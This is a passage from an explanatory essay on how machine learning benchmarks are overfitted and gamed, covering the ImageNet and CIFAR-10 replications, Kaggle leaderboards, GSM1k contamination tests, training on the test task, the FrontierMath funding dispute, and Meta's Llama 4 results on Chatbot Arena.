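Suppose the organiser of the yes/no test sets a margin of 1 point. The first random list scores about 50 per cent. A later list must score above 51 to change the leaderboard, and about one in 44 will. The next change then requires a score above 52, which random lists almost never reach. Over 1,000 submissions, the entrant will probably see the score change only once. For nearly all the other lists, the entrant can't tell whether they scored slightly above or slightly below half, and so doesn't know which ones to flip.

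After k submissions scored on n test examples, the error in a Kaggle-style public leaderboard grows in the worst case in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the Kaggle-style worst case by 10 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.4. Hardt (2017) later improved the guarantee in *Climbing a shaky ladder* by adding some randomness to the rule.

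Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the rule that sets its margin automatically. The rankings hardly changed. This showed that the rule did no harm in an ordinary contest, but gave no evidence that it was needed there, because the entrants had barely overfitted.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* reports that the Ladder can fail badly on small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when an entrant uses several accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser would need about 30 times as many photographs against 30 accounts.

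The rule also reduces some of the speed that makes benchmarks useful, because it hides tiny gains like those that speech researchers in DARPA's programme relied on.

### New photographs for old tests

Researchers did not use the Ladder on ImageNet. Most papers reported results on its validation set of 50,000 photographs, whose answers were public, and anyone could test on them as often as they liked. If reuse makes a test's results unreliable, it should have done so here.

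Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by remaking the ImageNet test. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, from about the same years. They hired workers on the same online marketplace and gave them the original instructions. The new test had 10,000 photographs. They also remade CIFAR-10, a popular test with tiny images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, using 2,000 new images. They then ran published models from about a decade on the old and new tests.

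Every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Here are some of the ImageNet results, where each model gets only one guess:

| Model | Old test (per cent) | New test (per cent) | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
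| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

With five guesses per photograph, the best model's accuracy fell from 96 per cent on the old photographs to 90 per cent on the new ones, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. A model that seemed better than a person on the old photographs made errors on the new ones at about twice the rate the person had on the old ones, although nobody had measured how well people would do on the new ones.

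The ranking barely changed, however. Scores on the new ImageNet test followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was 10 points better on the old photographs was about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference was larger, with each extra point on the old test matched by about 1.69 points on the new one. The group had seen the same pattern in an earlier trial on CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

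### What caused the drop

The obvious suspect was overfitting from years of tuning on the same photographs. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that their new photographs were harder. They split the drop into three parts, which correspond to the terms of the receipt example:

drop = test-specific gain + difference in difficulty + luck

With 10,000 photographs, luck could account for only about 1 point of the drop. To separate the other two explanations, the researchers compared the drop for earlier and later models. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have lost more on new photographs if tuning had inflated the scores, but they lost slightly less.

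Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test's difficulty can shift. At least ten workers had marked whether each candidate photograph belonged to its category. The researchers built three versions of the new test from the same pool and checked by hand that the labels were right. In the version with the clearest photographs, an average of 93 per cent of workers had agreed with the label, and models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. When average agreement was 85 per cent, models scored 3 points lower than on the original, and at 73 per cent they scored 12 points lower. A seemingly minor choice about which correctly labelled photographs to include moved scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best model and the weakest neural networks after AlexNet.

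That makes their explanation plausible but incomplete. Workers picked the original photographs 71 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as for the hardest new version. By this measure the two sets should have been about equally difficult, yet the models scored 12 points lower on the new one. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how people had labelled the photographs, but could not say what made the new ones harder.

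They also conceded that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not change the ranking. To rule that out, researchers would need photographs from the original collection that someone had kept secret for years, and the group knew of none. Their results are strong evidence that the improvement from AlexNet to the models of 2018 was real, but weaker evidence about whether any one model's score was accurate.

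### 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle's contests avoid this problem because each test is split at random. The public and private questions should be equally hard, so a gap between an entrant's two scores must come from overfitting or luck. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

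The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests that used plain accuracy as the metric. Three had substantial gaps between public and private scores, and all three had a known flaw. In one, where a robot had to identify floor surfaces, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The third had a public test set of just 90 items. In the other 31 contests, the public scores were a good guide to the private ones. They also found little sign of substantial overfitting across the wider collection of contests.

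The top submissions seemed most likely to be overfitted, so the researchers examined the best tenth separately. Public scores in this group were about 1 point too high in a contest on insurance purchases and about 1 point too low in one on speech recognition. Using a stricter statistical test, the researchers found more gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the top submissions. But some of these contests had more than 100,000 test items, enough to detect even a tiny difference. Some overfitting probably occurred, and it typically added less than 1 percentage point.

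This is good evidence about ordinary tuning but much weaker evidence about gaming, because Kaggle had removed most of the reward for gaming. The private score determined the winner, and Kaggle also limited how often people could submit. A company that advertises its score on a public test is not also judged on a private one. Even so, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, reports that entrants sometimes overfitted the public leaderboard, so it compares the agents with the private leaderboard instead.

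### Why there was so little overfitting

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer the most carefully measured explanation, that the models were very alike. They took 66 ImageNet models and checked how often the two models in each of the 2,145 possible pairs were both right or both wrong about a photograph. The models would have matched on about 62 per cent of photographs if their errors had been unrelated, but they matched on 85 per cent. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8 per cent of the photographs and wrong about another 4.7 per cent.

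If a test contains too many easy pictures of spaniels, it raises the scores of similar models by about the same amount, so choosing the top scorer inflates the score little further. By the standard calculation, people could test about 257,000 models on 50,000 photographs with a 95 per cent chance that every model's score would be within 1 percentage point of its true accuracy. Allowing for the measured similarity between models raises that number about fourfold, and an additional assumption about how their errors overlap raises it to about 100 million. These figures apply to models chosen in advance. When people choose each model in light of earlier scores, the calculation has to cover every model they might have tried, so the larger allowance matters.

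Similarity still leaves room for progress, since two models that match on 85 per cent of photographs can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points. But the similarity that helps protect a test from overfitting may partly reflect the monoculture that Koch and Peterson complain about, so a field with more varied methods might overfit its tests sooner.

Other researchers have suggested further reasons:

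- Blum and Hardt point out that people may follow the Ladder without knowing it. A researcher who only asks whether a new model clearly beats the old one, and ignores everything else in the scores, learns very little about the hidden answers.
- Recht and colleagues note that researchers can only test models that they can actually train. Nearly all of them used the same training photographs and similar training methods, which leaves far fewer possibilities than the random lists in the yes/no example.
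- Mania and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman and others suggesting that a test with many categories is harder to overfit. ImageNet has 1,000, while the yes/no test has two.

Recht and colleagues had little evidence for preferring one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues think several of them operate together.

Moritz Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, argues more broadly in the 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a benchmark's main product is its ranking of models, and that scores matter much less. Recht's results fit this view well.

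Hardt's group also ran a tougher check using ImageNot, a dataset they built with the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They took its pictures from a messy web crawl and chose them by their captions, with no human sorting. When researchers trained the well-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, according to Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Each also improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount. This goes further than Recht's experiment because it suggests that the designs that did best on ImageNet were better in general, including on pictures that looked nothing like ImageNet's.

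A researcher can choose which design to build on from a ranking alone, but a hospital also needs to know how often a system will misread a scan. ImageNet could therefore speed up research even while its scores overstated what the systems could do elsewhere.

### What changed with language models

All this evidence comes from a period when a model usually did one task and researchers trained competing models on the same data. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task, changed both conditions. In Quanta Magazine, John Pavlus writes that Hardt now sees benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt's essay introducing the book, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes three problems.

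The first is that nobody outside a company knows what its model has trained on. The training data may include the test questions themselves, which is called contamination, or it may include similar questions that a rival model has not trained on. Either can change the ranking as well as the scores. Hardt proposes training every model on the same material for a task just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

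Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter, and warns that adding weak candidates can change which strong one wins. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, A has the better average rank of the two. Suppose two weak models then enter, and they come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task, and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

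Hardt's last concern is who will grade answers once models know more than the people testing them. Developers can ask one model to grade another, but model graders tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

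Constantly renewing the test may not solve the problem either. Some researchers have proposed *dynamic benchmarks*, in which people keep adding questions that the current models get wrong. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

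## Grade-school mathematics: old tests rebuilt with new questions

Developers train language models on text from across the web, and most popular benchmarks are on the web too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several ways test questions can get into training data. A web crawl can pick up the question itself, or a paraphrase that a search for exact copies will miss. A developer can also train on a dataset someone else built from the benchmark.

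Careful developers check for this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for exact copies, near copies and questions with similar content. Outsiders can rarely repeat this check, because the leading companies keep their training data secret. But they can make a new test of the same kind and see whether the scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

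### A second GSM8K

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, in 2021. By June 2024 the top models were reporting scores above 95 per cent. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe how their company, Scale AI, built a replacement with 1,205 new problems, GSM1k. Here is a problem from each set, slightly reworded:

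| | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Twice a week, James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends. How many pages is that in a year? | Bernie, a guitarist, breaks 3 strings a week and pays $3 for each new one. What do the strings cost in a year? |
| Answer | 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624 | 3 × 3 × 52 = 468 |

A model that has memorised the answer 624 can get the first problem right without multiplying, but it has to work out the second. If the two sets are equally hard, only test-specific gain and luck can make a model score higher on the old set.

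The remade ImageNet test was probably harder than the original, which made its results difficult to interpret. Zhang and colleagues worked hard to avoid this. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with the same number of steps. A second person then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw it out if the two answers differed. These checks and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because earlier research had found that models struggle with big numbers.

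They then tested the match on people. Nineteen tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Another 14 solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k may even be slightly easier. The team also tried two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between the two sets. That check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solved less than 1 per cent of the problems in either set.

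All this cost about $180,000 in pay. Scale AI withheld the new problems to keep them out of training data and promised to publish them by June 2025.

### How much the scores fell

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, and 52 of them did worse on the new problems. Many of those drops mean little, because chance typically changes the gap between the two scores by 1 or 2 points. But nine models dropped by at least 5 points. The first seven rows below show the largest drop in each of seven model families, and the rest show some of the leading models of the time. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores.

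| Model | GSM8K (per cent) | GSM1k (per cent) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Command | 44.7 | 38.3 | 6.5 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5 | 89.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
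| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped. The developers of the leading models may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having trained on the old questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

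The figures for single models are unreliable, though the pattern across model families is more robust. When the researchers changed the worked examples before each question, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. A DeepSeek mathematics model's GSM8K score rose from 19 per cent to 76 per cent, and the model went from scoring 3 points higher on the new problems than on GSM8K to scoring 6 points lower.

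Even the models with large drops in score could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Signs of memorisation

A drop doesn't reveal its cause, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised GSM8K. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and it tends to assign higher ones to text it trained on. The researchers calculated how readily each model would produce the GSM8K test set word for word:

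(1/c) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th piece of text, p is the probability the model assigns to it given the text before it, and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings are identical).

So memorisation probably explains some of the drops, but there are exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low value on this measure. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that GSM8K's lines of reasoning, without the questions, reached the model through the grader. The published training data for the Llemma models contains a few GSM8K problems, yet the models did about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K.

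Developers can also overfit to a test without training on any of its questions, by collecting very similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. Zhang and colleagues write that some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard seemed to be "primarily gaming" GSM8K. The drops in score are as consistent with careless data collection as with gaming.

### Contests as a supply of new questions

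GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, since school arithmetic no longer separates the best models. Its successors use harder questions that take less effort to obtain, because they come from mathematics competitions, which need original problems every year. A model released before a contest can't have trained on its problems.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, usually within hours or days of each contest. The model runs cost about $2,000. To look for contamination, they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Because one year's paper can be harder than another's, they used human contestants' scores to account for differences in difficulty. If the score needed to beat 90 per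 cent of contestants fell from 60 to 50, for example, they would expect a model's score to fall about as much.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this yardstick predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous university-run contest whose problems are probably rarer in training data. This is strong evidence of contamination for QwQ, but somewhat weaker evidence for models with smaller gaps, because an AIME has only 30 problems and some that are easy for teenagers may be hard for models.

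New contests can also contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 such problems among the 30 in AIME 2025 and 1 among the 30 in HMMT. Most were easy, and the researchers judged that they did not affect the overall results.

Results from the new contests also confirmed that much of the progress was real. GPT-5 averaged 91 per cent on four 2025 competitions that require only final answers. It beat the top 1 per cent of human contestants on both AIME and HMMT. The researchers warned that such contests might be too easy for the best models by 2026.

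Some of the newest tests use questions that nobody has answered yet. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes two of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems and OEIS Open, which accept only answers that a computer can check. A model can't have memorised the solutions, though it can still benefit from published work on the problems.

### Practising the kind of question

New questions can't reveal every kind of preparation. If a developer trains a model on half a million school arithmetic problems, none of them from GSM8K, the model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k will rise together, and the gap between them will stay at zero.

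Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. They also count subtler practices, such as rewriting training text as questions and answers, or choosing the training data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They studied 56 models that developers had published as general-purpose base models, and compared those trained before November 2023 with later ones. Around that time, developers began describing such practices in their technical reports.

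More computing power usually means higher scores, so the researchers had to allow for it. They fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches cₑ and then rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

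The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models' advantage was about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance. Models with more computing power still scored higher, so the practice had not made all the models alike.

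Two further experiments support this explanation:

- The researchers gave some of the extra practice to copies of the older models. The copies then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much like the advantage of the newer models. When both groups got the full practice, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.
- They took two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, on which the newer models had no clear advantage, and changed only the format. Models had been scored on how probable they found each possible answer. Now they had to choose from a list, as in MMLU, and the newer ones led by 11 to 12 points.

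The reverse test removed the answer choices from MMLU, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. They had become better at multiple-choice questions but did not seem to know more. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because both formats tested the same facts.

The adjustment also changed the ranking of model families. Qwen 1.5 had looked much better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had seemed to do no better than guessing, but after equal practice all three performed about equally well for their computing power. Across all the models, the apparent progress since November 2023 at a given level of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

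The newer models could still be better to use. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B and took about as much computing power to train, but it costs much less to run because it is far smaller.

### When practice is gaming

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is "not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban the practice, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers think banning test practice would be just as hopeless, so they would rather give every model the same amount of practice.

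Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, are less forgiving. They consider developers' choice of training examples that closely resemble a test to be an implicit form of gaming, and say its effect is similar to memorisation. Their example is the coding test SWE-bench. People had the same disagreement about coaching pupils in Texarkana.

Whether a gain from practice is misleading depends on what the score is supposed to show. GSM8K tests arithmetic, so a model that practises arithmetic problems and then solves new ones has learned what the test measures. Practice at picking from four options also raises a model's MMLU score, but people read that score as a measure of knowledge. That gain is misleading even if the developer meant no harm, and it becomes gaming if the developer sought the higher score without the knowledge.

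The choice of model also depends on how it will be used. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks whether you would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better one who prepared less. A company that plans to train a model further for its own work should want the better student, so it should compare models after equal practice. Someone who will use the model as it is can reasonably prefer the one that is already prepared.

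### The FrontierMath dispute

Another way to prevent contamination is to keep the questions secret, but then it matters who can see them. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test made up of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has an exact answer that a computer can check. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical discovery, reports that models could solve only about 2 per cent of them at first.

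On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a score of 25.2 per cent on the test. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a further complaint, from a post on the forum LessWrong, that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

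Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, but would get only the problems for a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't mention who owned the problems or had access to them. It conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and promised to tell future contributors from the start.

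Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They argue that the deal "undermines the necessary conditions for meaningful and trustworthy benchmarking practices". During the original dispute, OpenAI's Nat McAleese had said that the company did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. This went further than a promise not to train on the data, because a company that had the answers could also test every new version of a model and keep the best, as Birch did with its receipts. Its rivals could not do the same.

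Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. According to Search Engine Journal, he promised an "airtight" evaluation on problems that OpenAI had never seen. The written terms were weaker, because OpenAI would receive those problems, though not the solutions.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in 2025, Epoch AI measured a lower score than the one OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives innocent explanations. The released model was a different version, which OpenAI had tuned for speed and everyday use, and Epoch AI had used a newer set of 290 problems instead of 180. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that by September 2025 no model had reached 25 per cent in Epoch AI's own tests.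 GPT-5 came closest, with 24.8 per cent.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But it had paid for the test, held most of the answers and advertised its own score, so accepting that score required a lot of trust in the company. The late disclosure made OpenAI harder to trust.

Epoch AI also found errors in 42 per cent of the test's problems. In June 2026 it released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of these problems. By that summer Claude Fable, whose developer Anthropic has no such access, had reached about 90 per cent, and OpenAI's latest models were only slightly ahead.

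## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing the best-scoring variant

Another way to keep test answers out of training data is to have no fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, a visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a highly critical study of the site, traces it to a collaboration between five universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. The site opened in May 2023 and collected more than 3 million votes in its first two years. By then journalists, companies and academics treated its ranking as the standard comparison of chatbots. The organisers later renamed the site LMArena and now call it Arena.

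In April 2025 Meta took second place on Arena with a model that the public could not download.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate athletes and video-game players. Each chatbot has a strength, β, and the chance that a voter prefers chatbot A to chatbot B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

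P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

A computer finds the strengths that make the whole record of votes most likely. The formula doesn't account for ties, so *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for scientific questions, counts half of the ties as wins for each side.

Arena then multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds a constant, which makes the ratings look like the Elo ratings of chess players. In those units the formula becomes:

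P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If chatbot A has a rating of 1,400 and chatbot B has 1,300, voters should prefer A in 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 per cent, of their contests, which Arena calls battles. A should beat chatbot C, rated 1,200, 76 per cent of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. These predictions are reliable only if voters judge all the chatbots on a similar mix of questions and chains of battles link every pair of chatbots.

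### Two versions of Maverick

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models that anyone could download. In its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's performance for its cost and mentioned an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

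Researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that the company had "optimized" the experimental version "for conversationality" and released a different one. Within days, Arena's organisers wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They also promised to rank the downloadable version and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

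Its answers in those battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A reporter who went through them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* had the impression that voters kept preferring answers that were wordy and often wrong, and was baffled by this. When Arena's optional style control setting was used to adjust the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. Presentation therefore explains part of its success, but it still ranked above nearly all its rivals after the adjustment.

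The downloadable version came 32nd, well short of second place. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time. The Decoder points out that the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little, so the drop in rank probably exaggerates the drop in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts the downloadable version 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time on a separate index that combines many other tests.

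A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, and blamed the uneven quality people saw on early problems at the services running the models. The Verge noted that Arena had no explicit rule against what Meta did with Maverick. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had been impressed by Maverick's second place until he learned of the small print. He told The Verge that the score was now "completely worthless to me", because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

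Meta advertised Maverick with a score that the downloadable Maverick could not match. Its launch post mentioned the experimental version, but few readers would have guessed how different it was from the released one, so this still counts as gaming. Making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to is ordinary product work, and the complaint against Meta would be much weaker if it had released the version it tested.

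The evidence that Meta was racing is mixed. The Verge cites a report in The Information that expectations for Llama 4 were especially high after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model. According to the same report, Meta repeatedly postponed the launch because Llama 4 fell short of internal targets, which suggests that being first was not its only concern. When asked why Meta had released the models on a Saturday, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied, "That's when it was ready."

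### The consequences inside Meta

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Each score could therefore be accurate even if no single model achieved all of them.

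LeCun's admission goes further than anything Meta had said, but it is probably second-hand. He had said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving after a disagreement about their future. He did not say anyone had trained on test questions.

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and many of its staff left. In June 2025, as part of a deal worth about $14 billion, Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which had built the GSM1k arithmetic test. Wang became LeCun's manager. It is hard to tell how much of this upheaval came from the misleading scores. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, mentions that Llama 4 had also flopped, which might have been reason enough.

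### 27 private variants

Singh and colleagues published their study of Arena later in April 2025. They combined records of 2 million battles with data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena let developers test unreleased models under invented names such as "goose" and "jerky", and published a score only if the developer released the model. Developers could therefore test N variants and publish only the best score, a form of selective reporting the researchers call *best-of-N*.

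To find out how common it was, they collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ratings. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it and 14 of the private models never gave a usable answer.

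According to the NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one developer tested 27 private variants and then made one model public in second place. The abstract does not name Meta.

Singh and colleagues also suspected that other companies had been doing this for some time. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Developing a new model takes longer than a week, so they think Google must have been testing several variants at once. The timing also looks like racing, but they had no count of private variants from 2024 to check either suspicion.

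Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's and Google's on Arena. They disclose this, and explain that they started the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's Aya Expanse model less often than its rivals. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena's organisers, who had their own reputation to defend, denied giving anyone special treatment. They wrote that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They said large companies tested more models because they built more, and that Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

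Cohere's researchers reply that they had never used private variants before, and submitted these to measure the advantage. It was only by talking to the organisers in November 2024 that they learned others were doing it. Both accounts can be true, because a rule open to everyone still favours developers who know about it and have the resources to use it.

### How much luck adds

If 27 variants are all equally good, the best of them should still score about two standard errors above its true rating, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. For a model that wins about half its battles, with no ties, this is roughly

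standard error ≈ 347 / √n rating points

where n is the number of votes. That comes to about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The expected advantage from publishing only the luckiest variant is then:

| Equally good variants tested | After 1,000 votes each (points) | After 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes, and found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6 per cent of battles instead of 50.

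Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains. Their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and a summary gives about 100 from only 10. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's team objects that these numbers depend almost entirely on the assumed spread in the variants' ratings. The objection seems right. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times what luck produces after 3,000 votes. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between variants or from very small numbers of votes.

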